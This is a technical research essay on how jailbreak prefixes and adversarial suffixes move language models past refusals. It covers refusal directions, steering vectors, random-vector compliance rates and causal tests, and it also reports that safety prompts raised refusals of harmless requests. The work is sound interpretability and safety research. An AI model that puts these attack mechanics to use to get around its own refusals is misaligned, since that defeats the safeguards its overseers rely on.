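The largest study of whether learned vectors represent concepts suggests that they do to some extent, although these results might seem to show otherwise. *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models* (Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues, 2025) trained 4,800 embeddings for 40 visual concepts, including vases, umbrellas and sombreros, using three models: one that generates images from text, one that finds objects in images and one that classifies images. Each embedding started from an "anchor", an ordinary word that might or might not be related to the concept.

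The researchers limited how far each embedding could move from its anchor. With a for the anchor's embedding and v for the learned one, the limit was

‖v − a‖ / (distance from a to the nearest other word) ≤ δ

and δ was 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. At 0.5 the anchor has to remain the nearest word. If the closest other word is at distance 10, for example, v can be at most 5 from the anchor, and is therefore at least 5 from every other word.

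Performance stopped improving at about δ = 0.5, when the embeddings' nearest word was still the anchor. Unrelated anchors worked as well as related ones. One embedding was closest to "cat" but made the image generator draw a vase.

Memorisation is not a natural explanation here, because Trabucco and colleagues trained each embedding on eight images and evaluated detection and classification on different images of the same concept. The embeddings therefore had a general effect that their position didn't reveal. Likewise, a nearest word such as "Linux" is poor evidence that a jailbreak prefix steers a concept, and an irrelevant nearest word is equally poor evidence that it only stores fixes. The analogy is limited, since many of the 40 concepts were everyday objects that the models already knew, and an embedding only had to call them up.

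In the same study, an embedding anchored to "strawberry" and trained for "sombrero" still produced strawberries when the researchers cut off the image generator's text encoder after its early layers. It produced a sombrero only when they kept the final layers. The concept therefore emerged during processing and was not present in the input vector's position, which is a reason to measure shifts at later layers.

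Transfer between models provides further evidence that the learned embeddings differ from words. Trabucco and colleagues fitted a linear map from one model's embedding space to another's, using over 40,000 shared words. Ordinary words left out of the fitting still worked in nearly every case after mapping, so the map had largely corrected for the difference in the models' coordinates. Learned embeddings, however, generally lost much of their effect. They apparently exploited details of one model that its ordinary words do not depend on. Trabucco and colleagues therefore compare the learned embeddings to adversarial attacks, although the embeddings produced a real concept.

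### What a short description leaves out

A researcher can also describe a prefix by its effect on the output, without looking at the vectors. The distillation study did this for the GPT-OSS prefix, which makes the model imitate a "teacher" that is better at mathematics. The teacher, the unmodified model and the model with the prefix each answered 100 held-out questions twice. The researchers then gave every model the same answers to read and compared its predictions with the teacher's at each token. They measured the difference by the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree:

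D(T‖A) = Σ p_T(w) ln [p_T(w) / p_A(w)]

Here p_T(w) and p_A(w) are the probabilities that the teacher T and another model A assign to token w. The share of the gap that A closes is

G = 1 − D(T‖A) / D(T‖S)

where S is the unmodified model. With the prefix, the average divergence on the teacher's answers fell from 0.225 to 0.030, closing 86.8% of the gap. The tokens that it made more probable included "But", "Check" and the question mark, and "So" and "Thus" became less probable. "It makes the model check its intermediate results" is therefore a fair summary.

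The researchers then put this summary into words and placed it where the prefix had been:

| Added to the unmodified model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Learned prefix | 86.8% |
| Instruction to question and check each intermediate result | 2.1% |
| Longer instruction to verify the work, including by a second method | 1.6% |
| Neutral instruction to read the problem carefully | 1.1% |
| Higher reasoning-effort setting | 0.0% |

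The instruction to check results did only one percentage point better than the neutral one, so a summary can be accurate and still reproduce almost none of the effect.

One reason is that a summary describes a general tendency, whereas the effect consists of particular changes at particular tokens. Suppose the teacher starts the next sentence with "But" 30% of the time after a risky calculation and 2% of the time after copying a fact from the question, while the unmodified model does so 5% of the time in both places. "The teacher says 'But' more often" is true, because its average is 16%. But a model that used "But" 16% of the time in both places would still say it far too often after copied facts, and would close only 49% of the gap if all other words are treated as a single alternative.

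The GPT-OSS prefix does seem to depend on such differences. When only response tokens can attend to the prefix, 80% of the improvement remains, compared with 33% when only input tokens can. The 80% fell to 28% when the researchers gave every response token the same average of what they would have read from the prefix at one early layer. Different response tokens evidently take different information from the same vectors.

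Another possible reason is that no instruction can put the model in the same state, just as no sequence of six coin flips matched the learned vectors in Genewein and colleagues' experiments. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) likewise predicts that a prefix will lose much of its benefit when converted into words, because the conversion discards a lot of information. A third possibility is that the model understood the instruction to check its work but didn't follow it very well.

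The comparison is somewhat unfair to the instructions. Training fitted the prefix to the teacher's answers, but the researchers wrote only a few instructions and did not search for the best wording. They report the comparison for a single prefix, without confidence intervals, and they measure agreement with the teacher rather than the number of correct solutions. A better instruction might close more than 2.1% of the gap, but it would have to be much better to approach 86.8%.

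A plausible summary of what a jailbreak prefix does may not describe how it works. Someone might correctly observe that a prefix makes a model treat "kill" as a computing term. To test whether this explains the jailbreak, one could drop the prefix and tell the model in plain words to read "kill" that way. If the model then answered only a few of the prompts it had refused, the change of meaning would leave most of the prefix's effect unexplained, and the rest could still be refusal suppression. If it answered nearly all of them, a change of meaning would at least be enough to produce the effect.

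### Judging a prefix by its behaviour

Given these problems, *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (Chen, 2026) characterises prefixes by which answers they change, rather than trying to translate them into words. The model is given syllogisms, such as "All ravens are birds, all birds are animals, therefore all ravens are animals". In one task it judges whether the conclusion follows, and in the other whether the three statements can all be true together. A program can compute the correct answers exactly. The prefixes had to turn correct answers into wrong ones, from "valid" to "invalid" or from "unsatisfiable" to "satisfiable".

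Memorisation of the training prompts is not a credible explanation for the prefixes' effects. Chen divided the 256 logical forms into training, development and test sets, keeping all four wordings of each form in the same set, so that no test item was a reworded training item. Some tests also used wordings or prompt phrasings that the prefix had not been trained on. In these tests, the prefixes flipped 72–90% of the targeted answers in Qwen3.6 35B, 53–72% in Qwen3 8B and 40–56% in Gemma 4 31B. Across four different divisions of the data, learned prefixes beat random ones of the same size in all 16 comparisons on Qwen3.6 and Gemma, by 37 to 99 percentage points. The exact rates are uncertain because each test set had only six targeted forms per task.

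Chen argues that the prefixes mostly created a preference for one answer, rather than changing how the models reason about logic. In many of the tests, the letters A and B swapped meanings from one question to the next, which rules out a preference for a letter but not for an answer such as "invalid". In Qwen3.6, just adding 2 to the score of the desired answer flipped 75% of the targeted answers in one task and 78% in the other, without making any correct answers of the other kind wrong.

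The obvious test of selectivity is weak here because only 24 of the 256 forms are valid and the prefixes pushed answers towards "invalid". A model that always answered "invalid" would flip every targeted answer and get every invalid form right, so it would appear to have changed only the intended cases. A study of jailbreaks has the same problem if it checks for side effects only on harmless requests that the model already answers.

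Prefixes trained on one task had little effect on the other. The best transfer was about 12% in Qwen3.6 and under 2% in Gemma. Low transfer between tasks is compatible with a crude answer preference, because the two tasks have different questions and answer words, and a preference for "invalid" has no direct counterpart in the satisfiability task. A comparison of jailbreak prefixes could have a similar problem if the narcotics requests were all commands and the weapons requests were all questions. A prefix might then fail to transfer because of the phrasing, which would look like a concept-specific effect. Requests in different categories should therefore have the same form.

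Chen also looked for the effect inside the models, by running each prompt with and without the prefix and copying representations from the second run into the first. The table gives the share of the prefix's effect on the answer scores that this removed, at the latest layer tested before the final one:

| Model | All prompt tokens restored | Answer position only | Syllogism only |
|---|---|---|---|
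| Qwen3.6 35B | 80% | 5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74% | 1% | 0% |

Restoring the syllogism's tokens made no difference, which fits an answer preference better than a change in how the model represents the logic. This isn't conclusive, because other tokens may already have picked up the relevant information from the syllogism by such a late layer. Restoring every prompt token also replaced the task instructions and the explanation of the answer letters, so we can't tell from the high figures in the first column which of these the prefix affected.

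### Prefixes trained to be readable

Two preliminary write-ups from 2026 describe attempts to make the vectors readable from the start. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* describes training the vectors inside a sentence frame, so that they have to function as part of an ordinary sentence. It then applies two tests. One prompts the model to describe the vectors' effect in plain language, and the other uses a sparse autoencoder to check whether the vectors activate the same latents as the written instruction they are meant to reproduce.

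The companion piece, *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization*, reports some odd descriptions. For one behaviour, the model's suggestions included the novelist J. G. Ballard, a "Bijagalese windjammer" and the voice of an apparently invented person. The paper acknowledges that "no single verbalization captures the full behavior" and treats the descriptions as complementary. They may well be complementary, but a model can also produce fluent descriptions that don't correspond to anything in the prefix. A stronger test would turn each description into an instruction and measure how much of the prefix's effect it reproduces, as the distillation study did.

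Even if the method works, it applies only to prefixes trained in this way, not to existing jailbreak prefixes. The latent test also needs a correct written instruction for comparison, and the correct description of a jailbreak prefix is in dispute. Self-description has a further problem, because a prefix that makes a model more compliant may also make it more willing to accept whatever description the question suggests. The researcher would need to offer false descriptions too and check whether the model rejects them.

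## Measuring the shift a prefix produces

Researchers can measure how a prefix moves the representations of the requests that follow it, without translating the prefix into words. As before, the shift Δ_i for request i is its representation with the prefix minus its representation without the prefix, at a given token and layer. The prefix moves every token to a later place in the sequence, so researchers have to compare the same word in both cases, such as "process" with and without the prefix. Some shift always appears, because any vectors placed before a request take attention away from it. Researchers can measure that effect alone by using random vectors of the same number and length as the prefix.

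### Two places to measure

The most useful places to measure the shift are the words that name the concept and the last position before the answer. A model computes the first word of its reply from the last position, so any working jailbreak has to change something there. Several studies found that jailbreak prompts resemble harmless prompts at that position, but Zhao and colleagues point out that this may only be because the model accepts both. The concept words come before the template and the reply, so a shift there is harder to explain as a by-product of the changed answer.

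The five explanations predict different shifts on unseen requests:

| Explanation | At the concept words | At the last position |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | No more than a random prefix produces | No more than a random prefix produces |
| Category shift | A common shift within the category, small or different elsewhere | Away from refusal, within the category only |
| Refusal suppression | Little movement along category or harmfulness directions | Away from refusal for everything the model would refuse |
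| Forced opening | Little movement | A common shift for all requests, including harmless ones |
| Unspecific disturbance | Possibly large, but unrelated to the category | Mostly in directions unrelated to refusal |

Training requests are less informative because a prefix that only memorised them could still produce a common shift. If it made the model begin its answers to twelve memorised questions with the same agreeable opening, those questions would share a shift at the last position, even if the prefix had no effect on a thirteenth question.

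### The shared-shift fraction

How far do the requests move together? One measure is the squared length of the mean shift divided by the mean squared length of the shifts:

S = ‖mean of Δ_i‖² / mean of ‖Δ_i‖²

Suppose two requests shift by (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their mean is (3, 0), with squared length 9, and each shift has squared length 10, so S is 0.9. If they shift by (3, 0) and (0, 3) instead, the mean is (1.5, 1.5), with squared length 4.5, and each shift has squared length 9, so S is 0.5. In general, n orthogonal shifts of equal length give an S of 1/n, which is the baseline for unrelated shifts. Opposed shifts can give a lower value. For example, (3, 0) and (−3, 0) give zero.

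For shifts of equal length with an average pairwise cosine similarity of c,

S = 1/n + c (n − 1)/n

When c is 0.1, S is 0.28 for five requests and 0.11 for a hundred. Comparing groups of different sizes therefore requires converting S back to c.

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) use a related idea to explain why neural networks generalise. In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, they argue that gradient descent exploits patterns common to the training examples where it can, and otherwise fits each example separately. In their toy problem, each of four training examples has its own feature, and all four share another. Each example's gradient has equal components along these two features, which gives S = 0.625. Without the shared feature, the gradients are orthogonal and S is 0.25, or 1/n. The model generalised to a fifth example only when there was a shared feature. The parallel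 is loose because gradients are not shifts in representation, but the contrast is the same as between steering a category and storing separate fixes.

The most important comparison is between S within a category and S across categories. Suppose a prefix moves two questions about processes by (3, 1) and (3, −1), and two about cooking by (1, 3) and (−1, 3). S is 0.9 within each category but only 0.45 across all four questions. Under refusal suppression, the cooking questions would move the same way as the process questions, and S across all four would also be 0.9.

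The pooled value can also fall because one category hardly moves. If the cooking questions shift by (0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, −0.1), S within cooking is still 0.9, because S doesn't depend on the overall length of the shifts, but the pooled value is 0.54. A study should therefore also report the average length of the shifts in each category and the cosine similarity between the category means.

### Which way the requests move

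A high S means that requests move together, but not in which direction. To find the direction, a researcher can project the mean shift onto unit directions for the category, for harmfulness and for refusal, each estimated from other prompts. Using the same prompts would bias the result, because their representations without the prefix, h(x_i), are added in the average for refused requests and subtracted in the shift. Any chance feature of those prompts that the prefix weakens would look like a push away from refusal.

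The directions also overlap. Joad and colleagues found that the hate speech and crime directions in Gemma had a cosine similarity of 0.92, so a shift of length 10 purely along the crime direction would have a component of 9.2 along the hate speech direction. To test for a category shift, one should first remove what the categories have in common, then check whether the rest of the shift matches the right category better than the others.

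A component of −4 along the refusal direction could be large or small. Dividing it by the distance between the average refused request and the average answered one gives the fraction of that distance the prefix covers. It also helps to compare the result with the same measurement along directions between arbitrary groups of prompts, because Reblitz-Richardson's estimates suggest that unrelated directions often look similar at the template token.

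### Separable points and random labels

The linear separability that Saraswatula and colleagues report means very little by itself in a space with thousands of dimensions. In a plane, a straight line can separate three points into two classes however they are labelled, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. The same holds for up to d + 1 points in general position in d dimensions, with a hyperplane in place of the line, so 200 representations with 4,096 entries each are separable even if the "refused" labels are assigned at random.

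Testing the boundary on held-out prompts removes most of this problem, but not all of it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a model's representations. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Nothing about grammar could help a probe predict these tags. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control:

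| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Although the test sentences were new, most of their words had appeared in training, so the probes could succeed by memorising words. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

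In a jailbreak study, near-copies of a request correspond to repeated words. A researcher could assign "refused" or "accepted" at random to each group of near-copies, train the same classifier, and test it on held-out members of those groups. High accuracy would mean that the classifier can succeed by recognising the groups. If the researcher instead holds out whole groups, accuracy should fall to 50%, and higher accuracy points to a fault in the procedure.

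Choosing the best layer after seeing the test results is one such fault. With 20 test prompts and random labels, a classifier has a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right. If a researcher tries 32 layers and their results are independent, the best one will reach at least 75% about half the time. Real layers are correlated, so the actual chance is lower. Repeating the whole analysis with shuffled labels gives the right baseline. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this with ten reshufflings on three artificial tasks. On one of them, where guessing gives 50%, average accuracy on the shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached almost 100%.

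High accuracy on random labels can come from the representations rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through prompting and found that it reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, although other evidence in the paper suggested that it was highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task comes only from the probe. Representations contain word identity, which is all a probe needs to predict the random tags. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents control tasks as a baseline for judging probes.

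### The 2024 picture of jailbreaks

Many claims about representation space come from two-dimensional plots. For example, in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) ran principal component analysis on the last-token representations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. This method finds the directions along which data vary most. They then projected jailbreak prompts onto the resulting plane.

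In Llama 2 7B, the two groups were clearly separated. The first component explained 46.4% of the variance and the second only 4.0%, so the plot left out about half of the variance and its vertical axis showed very little. The harmful and harmless prompts alone determined the plane, so the plot would not show a jailbreak moving a request outside that plane, perhaps in a direction specific to narcotics.

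A plot can also hide a real difference. One axis can separate two groups almost perfectly even when the difference between them is a small share of the variance in the whole space. Suppose the group means lie at −1 and +1 on that axis, with a standard deviation of 0.2 around each, and the other axes together add a variance of 11.5. The difference between the groups is then 8% of the total. Lin and colleagues found the same share in Gemma 7B, so it doesn't support their conclusion that the model does not distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones well.

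Lin and colleagues also measured how far jailbreaks moved along the line from the centre of the harmful prompts to the centre of the harmless ones. Converting their distances into shares of that gap, relative to the original requests, gives:

| Model | Optimised suffixes: failed | Optimised suffixes: successful | Automated rewrites: failed | Automated rewrites: successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14% | 44% | 52% | 62% |
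| Llama 2 13B | 16% | 52% | 54% | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 20% | 33% | 36% |
| Gemma 7B | 39% | 42% | 47% | 45% |

Lin and colleagues report that successful attacks moved further than failed ones in nearly every case. But the difference was large only for suffixes in the two Llama 2 models, and failed rewrites moved further than successful suffixes in all four models. Moving towards the harmless prompts is evidently not enough for an attack to succeed, although some of the failures were off-topic replies rather than refusals.

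These are distances between group averages, not shifts of individual requests. The attacks may have succeeded mainly on requests that the model refused less firmly to begin with. Lin and colleagues also took the representations from the final layer, close to the output, where a move towards harmless prompts may reflect little more than the model's acceptance of the request.

### Harmless requests need their own baseline

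Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, compiled the harmful and harmless prompts that Lin and colleagues later used. They wrote the prompts in pairs that share a verb, such as disposing of evidence and disposing of recyclable materials, and kept the lengths similar. They then put written safety instructions before the prompts and ran them on eight models with about 7 billion parameters each.

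The instructions moved harmful and harmless requests in similar directions, usually towards refusal, without making the two groups noticeably easier to tell apart. Llama 2's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 4% to between 10% and 21%, depending on the instruction. If Zheng and colleagues had looked only at harmful requests, they might have concluded that safety instructions help models recognise harm.

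A jailbreak prefix could mislead in the same way. If it moves narcotics requests 5 units away from refusal and gardening questions 4 units, most of the shift has nothing to do with narcotics. But a smaller shift for gardening wouldn't prove that the prefix is specific to narcotics, because requests the model already answers have little refusal signal to lose. Refused requests from other categories are a fairer comparison.

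Zheng and colleagues also optimised continuous safety prompts, learned prefixes used for defence, to move harmful requests towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. With a prefix initialised from Llama 2's official safety prompt, compliance with AdvBench requests fell from 10.3% to 1.4%. If such a prefix works as intended, its shifts largely cancel when averaged over both kinds of request. S would then be close to zero even though the prefix acts along a single direction, so a low S across all requests does not prove memorisation.

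### A common component across jailbreaks

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, come closer to measuring shifts as defined here. For each type of jailbreak, they subtracted the plain request's representation at the last instruction token from the jailbroken version's, and averaged the differences over 282 requests. In four models that are fairly easy to jailbreak, the mean shifts for 12–14 types had average cosine similarities of 0.49–0.66. With the mean shifts scaled to equal length, that corresponds to a shared-shift fraction of roughly 0.5–0.7, far above the 0.07–0.08 for unrelated shifts.

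The shift from translating requests into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak, was much less similar to the jailbreak shifts than they were to each other, and so was a vector for happiness. These two controls make it less likely that all vectors in these models point the same way. Removing the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak shifts reduced their similarity only slightly. The jailbreak shifts therefore seem to share more than lower harmfulness, though a single estimated direction may not capture everything the model represents about harm.

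The size of the drop in harmfulness did not track success either. One role-play jailbreak worked on about 96% of requests in a Qwen model, though its drop was comparatively small. But these averages compare types of jailbreak, each across requests on many subjects. A test for a category shift would keep the prefix the same and compare subjects.

### Optimised suffixes and refusal

The most detailed statistics come from an October 2025 study, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* by Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025). They optimised strings of ordinary tokens, each for one JailbreakBench request, and tried them on the other requests. For two small models they produced 10,000 suffixes each, and for two larger ones they used a single suffix per request. They then related success to three quantities, measured at the end of the instruction:

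- refusal connectivity, the component of the plain request along the refusal direction;
- suffix push, the amount by which the suffix reduces that component;
- orthogonal shift, the length of the rest of the movement.

If the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a suffix moves a request from (5, 1) to (2, 5), the connectivity is 5, the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4. The squared length of the whole shift is 3² + 4² = 25, and 64% of that is orthogonal to the refusal direction.

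Ball, Hasrati and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with all three quantities and their interactions. Its coefficients give the following predicted success rates, with everything else at its average:

| Model | Average case | Push one standard deviation higher | Orthogonal shift one standard deviation higher | Pseudo R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 7.9% | 50% | 9.2% | 0.28 |
| Vicuna 13B | 30% | 56% | 36% | 0.07 |
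| Llama 2 7B | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.1% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.13 |

The push has the largest effect in every model, and its effect is especially large in Qwen. In Llama 2, the orthogonal shift matters almost as much. The pseudo R² measures how much the regression improves on predicting the same success rate for every pair. By this measure, the regression leaves most of the variation unexplained, especially in Vicuna. Pairs that share a request or a suffix are not independent, so the study's very small p-values probably overstate its precision.

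Requests more closely aligned with refusal were harder to jailbreak in three of the models. In Qwen, the coefficient for this alignment, called connectivity, was −0.12 when it was the only predictor but −1.43 alongside the others. Connectivity and the suffix's push overlap by definition, because the push is the request's initial refusal component minus what remains after the suffix is added. A request that starts with a larger component can also lose more of it. Jailbreak success may therefore depend on how much of the component remains rather than how far the suffix moves it.

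When Ball, Hasrati and colleagues had a model rephrase the requests, versions with a larger refusal component were again somewhat harder to jailbreak. The correlations were −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2, which account for about 1% and 3% of the variance.

If suffixes acted on categories, a suffix optimised for one request should work much better on requests with similar meanings. Similarity had only small effects, with standardised coefficients of 0.09–0.25 in the two small models. Adding it to the main regression raised the pseudo R² from 0.13 to 0.14 in Llama 3.2, but from 0.07 to 0.12 in Vicuna, where meaning may play a larger part. These results are evidence against a strong category effect for suffixes, though the study included no direct comparison of transfer within and across JailbreakBench's ten categories.

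### From suffixes to learned prefixes

The three measures apply unchanged to learned prefixes, because they require only a representation with the attack and one without it. It is also reasonable to expect a strong push away from refusal at the last position, since a prefix has to prevent the same refusals. Finding that push would favour refusal suppression over a category shift only if it also appeared for refused requests in other categories.

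The suffix study's coefficients probably don't apply to prefixes. A suffix puts extra text between the request and the point of measurement, so part of its orthogonal shift may reflect the presence of that text. A suffix also can't change how the model represents the concept words, which come before it, so the study contains no evidence about how a prefix affects them. Each suffix came from a single request, whereas a universal prefix has to work on many, which should favour shifts shared across requests.

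Continuous vectors are also less constrained than real tokens. *Steerable by Design* (2026) tested attacks on a specially built model that gives each token one input embedding and 14 further vectors for use inside the network. When the attacks optimised all 15 vectors freely, more than a third of the entries in the 14 further vectors fell outside the range of any real token, but the input embeddings stayed almost entirely within range. A learned prefix in an ordinary model can change only the input embeddings, so the freedom to leave that range may matter less for ordinary prefixes than the result for the further vectors suggests. A prefix can still combine values within the range in ways that no token does.

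## Testing whether the shift causes the behaviour

A prefix can produce a large, consistent shift that doesn't cause the model to answer. For example, a prefix might move requests about medicines along a direction specific to medicines, and also weaken refusal in general. Any measurement of the representations would show what looks like a category shift, even if the model would have answered just as readily without that shift.

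*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an extreme example from GPT-2 Small. It used sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something away, so the next word should be "Mary". One direction inside a layer clearly separated sentences that named Mary first from those that named John first. Yet swapping the value along that direction between two sentences had no effect on the model's answers, because the next matrix multiplies that direction by zero.

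To test whether a shift causes the behaviour, a researcher has to change the shift and see whether the reply changes. This requires four tests, in this order: whether the shift alone produces the effect (sufficiency), whether the effect disappears without the shift (necessity), whether the shift acts through the words that name the concept (location), and whether replies to other requests stay the same (specificity).

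### A harmless example

Researchers can run all four tests without any harmful content by using incomplete requests, since refusals of these are among the kinds that Joad and colleagues studied. At the start of a conversation, a model will usually decline to "summarise the report I sent earlier" because there is no report. Suppose a researcher trains a prefix that makes the model invent a summary instead. The prefix might have changed how the model represents "the report I sent earlier", as if the report were present. Or it might have made the model less likely to decline requests in general, including those beyond its abilities, such as "book me a table for tonight".

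The wording of the request matters because the model can already detect that no report came before by the time it processes the word "earlier". If the request were to "summarise the following report", the report could still come after the request, so the model could not detect that it was missing at any word in the request.

The table gives invented success rates for two imaginary prefixes, both trained on requests about missing documents. Prefix A shifts the category and prefix B suppresses refusal in general. For each prefix, the researcher estimates the mean shift, v, from one set of missing-document requests and tests it on another.

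| Condition (invented figures) | A: missing documents | A: unsupported requests | B: missing documents | B: unsupported requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Prefix | 90% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| v added, no prefix | 75% | 9% | 80% | 72% |
| Random vector of equal length added, no prefix | 10% | 8% | 10% | 8% |
| Prefix, with the shift along v undone | 15% | 6% | 12% | 10% |
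| Prefix, with an equally large random change | 80% | 9% | 80% | 70% |
| Prefix, with the concept words restored | 20% | – | 86% | – |
| Prefix, with as many other words restored | 84% | – | 87% | – |

### Sufficiency: the shift without the prefix

For this test, the researcher leaves out the prefix and adds v to the representations of unseen requests, at the same layer and positions where the shift was measured. If s₀ is the success rate with no intervention, s_p the rate with the prefix and s_v the rate with v alone, the share of the effect that v reproduces is

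(s_v − s₀) / (s_p − s₀)

For prefix A this is 70/85, or 0.82, compared with 0.06 for a random vector. A category-level direction should give a similarly high value on unseen requests from the category. If v does no better than random vectors, it doesn't produce the effect by itself, at least at that layer and those positions.

A failure needs careful interpretation, though, because the mean shift summarises the prefix's effect poorly if the shared-shift fraction is low. The prefix also acts in every layer, and reply tokens can attend to it directly, so adding one vector at one layer may leave out much of its effect.

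A successful result needs to be interpreted with just as much care, because random vectors can also stop refusals. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports compliance rates of 2–27% with such vectors. In the study's largest test, which combined 1,000 random directions with 100 harmful requests, Llama 3 8B complied 17% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 10%. The judge was told to count incoherent answers as safe, so garbled replies don't explain these rates. The vectors were about as long as the model's own representations or longer, so shorter ones might have less effect. A sufficiency test therefore needs to compare v with random vectors of the same length.

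The comparison also needs more than one random direction. If v is no different from a random direction, it has a 1 in 20 chance of beating 19 others, so 19 is about the minimum for a convincing comparison. Directions with a known meaning can mislead too. *The Rogue Scalpel* tested 1,000 sparse autoencoder latents in Llama 3.1 8B, and 668 of them led the model to comply with at least five of the 100 requests. The most effective latent, labelled "brand identity", worked on 49. That result is weak evidence that the model refuses harmful requests because of how it represents brands. A direction labelled "narcotics" that stopped refusals of narcotics requests would deserve the same suspicion until it had passed the other tests.

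The study's most important finding for learned prefixes is that perturbations chosen using a single harmful prompt could raise compliance on unseen prompts about other subjects. The size of the effect varied greatly between models, and in one model the chosen perturbations did worse than random ones. Still, the perturbations began as random noise, and the researchers selected them only by whether they worked on one prompt.

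A likely explanation is that selecting for success favours perturbations that happen to weaken refusal slightly, which helps with requests on any subject. Gradient descent selects much more strongly, so a prefix trained only on narcotics requests could easily work by weakening refusal in the same way. Its success on unseen narcotics requests would show that it generalises beyond its training prompts, but not that it steers the concept of narcotics.

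### Necessity: the prefix without the shift

A direction can be sufficient without being what the prefix relies on. For example, a prefix might both shift the category and force a compliant opening, either of which would be enough. To test necessity, the researcher keeps the prefix and removes the shift along v. Ablation, the obvious method, sets the component along v to zero, which may not undo the shift. Suppose the component along the refusal direction is 6 without the prefix and 2 with it. Ablation lowers it to 0, even further from refusal, so the model will probably keep answering even though the prefix works by lowering this component.

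It is better to restore the value that the component would have had without the prefix:

h′ = h(p, x) − (Δ(x) · u) u

where u is v scaled to unit length. In the example, this returns the component to 6 and leaves the rest of the prefix's effect in place. If refusals come back on unseen requests, the prefix depends on that component. If they don't, either the component is unnecessary or later layers have brought the shift back, because their attention heads can still read the prefix. Repeating the restoration in every later layer distinguishes these possibilities.

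Adding a random change as large as the one the restoration made is a fairer control than undoing the shift along a random direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a shift's component along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 of the shift's length, so undoing it barely changes the representation and the model will almost certainly keep answering. In the invented figures, restoring the component along v removes 0.88 of prefix A's effect, and the random change removes 0.12.

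In Ball and colleagues' work on classes of jailbreaks, random changes made a considerable difference. They used the mean shift for each type as a vector and subtracted it while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded. The test used 20 examples of each type. By construction, the success rate without steering was 100%, so it could only fall. The table shows the averages for four models that are fairly easy to jailbreak:

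| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without the harmfulness direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 2% | 48% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 2% | 40% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 0.1% | 30% |
| MPT 7B | 71% | 5% | 7% |

Random vectors alone stopped between 29% and 43% of the jailbreaks. Noise can therefore stop a jailbreak just as it can stop a refusal, and a necessity test without a matched random control could lead researchers to attribute much of that effect to v.

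The jailbreak vectors were far better than noise at stopping jailbreaks, even across types whose text has little in common. For example, a vector from optimised strings of gibberish stopped role-play jailbreaks. Three Llama models that resist most jailbreaks gave similar results, though from only 37 to 50 examples each. Adding the vectors to plain requests also induced jailbreaks much more often than adding random vectors did. These results are good evidence that different jailbreaks share a causally important component.

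Part of that component seems to be reduced harmfulness. When Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction from the vectors, the vectors stopped far fewer jailbreaks in every model except MPT. In Vicuna 13B, they worked only moderately better than noise, with 48% of jailbreaks succeeding against 66% for noise. The vectors probably share something besides harmfulness.

The experiment is weaker as a test of what each jailbreak depends on. It subtracts a fixed vector, which may push a request well past its original position instead of returning it there. If the vector points away from harmfulness, subtracting it makes any request look more harmful, and the model may then refuse regardless of how the jailbreak worked. Qwen refused nearly everything after steering, and its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 16 percentage points, compared with at most 2.8 for the Vicuna and MPT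 models. The main results don't show how often the steered models refused ordinary harmless requests.

The results also aren't direct evidence against category shifts, because each vector is an average over requests on many subjects. If a type of jailbreak moved drug requests one way and hacking requests another, those differences would largely cancel in the average. The results make it more plausible that a learned prefix also uses the shared component, but testing this would require extracting vectors from prefixes trained on different subjects and checking whether each vector could undo the effects of the other prefixes.

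### Location: the concept's own words

Prefixes A and B both pass the first two tests, because a vector that suppresses refusal in general can also be sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. If a category shift causes the behaviour, the effect should also depend on how the model represents the words that name the concept.

To test this, the researcher runs each request with and without the prefix, then copies the representations of the concept words from the run without the prefix into the run with it. The prefix still influences the rest of the request. For prefix A, restoring "the report I sent earlier" lowers the success rate from 90% to 20%, while restoring the same number of other words lowers it only to 84%. For prefix B, restoring the concept words makes almost no difference. In the reverse experiment, the researcher copies only the shifted representations of the concept words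 into a run without the prefix. This should make the model answer if the prefix works by shifting the concept's category.

We learn much less from restoring the last position before the reply, because fully restoring it just before the output would bring back the original first word whatever the prefix had done.

The layer matters too, because information moves from the concept words to later positions as the model processes a request. If information from "the report I sent earlier" has already reached the last position by the middle layers, restoring those words near the output will change nothing. Chen's experiments on syllogisms had this limitation. A failure to restore the behaviour counts against the category claim only if restoring the concept words fails at every layer, including the early ones.

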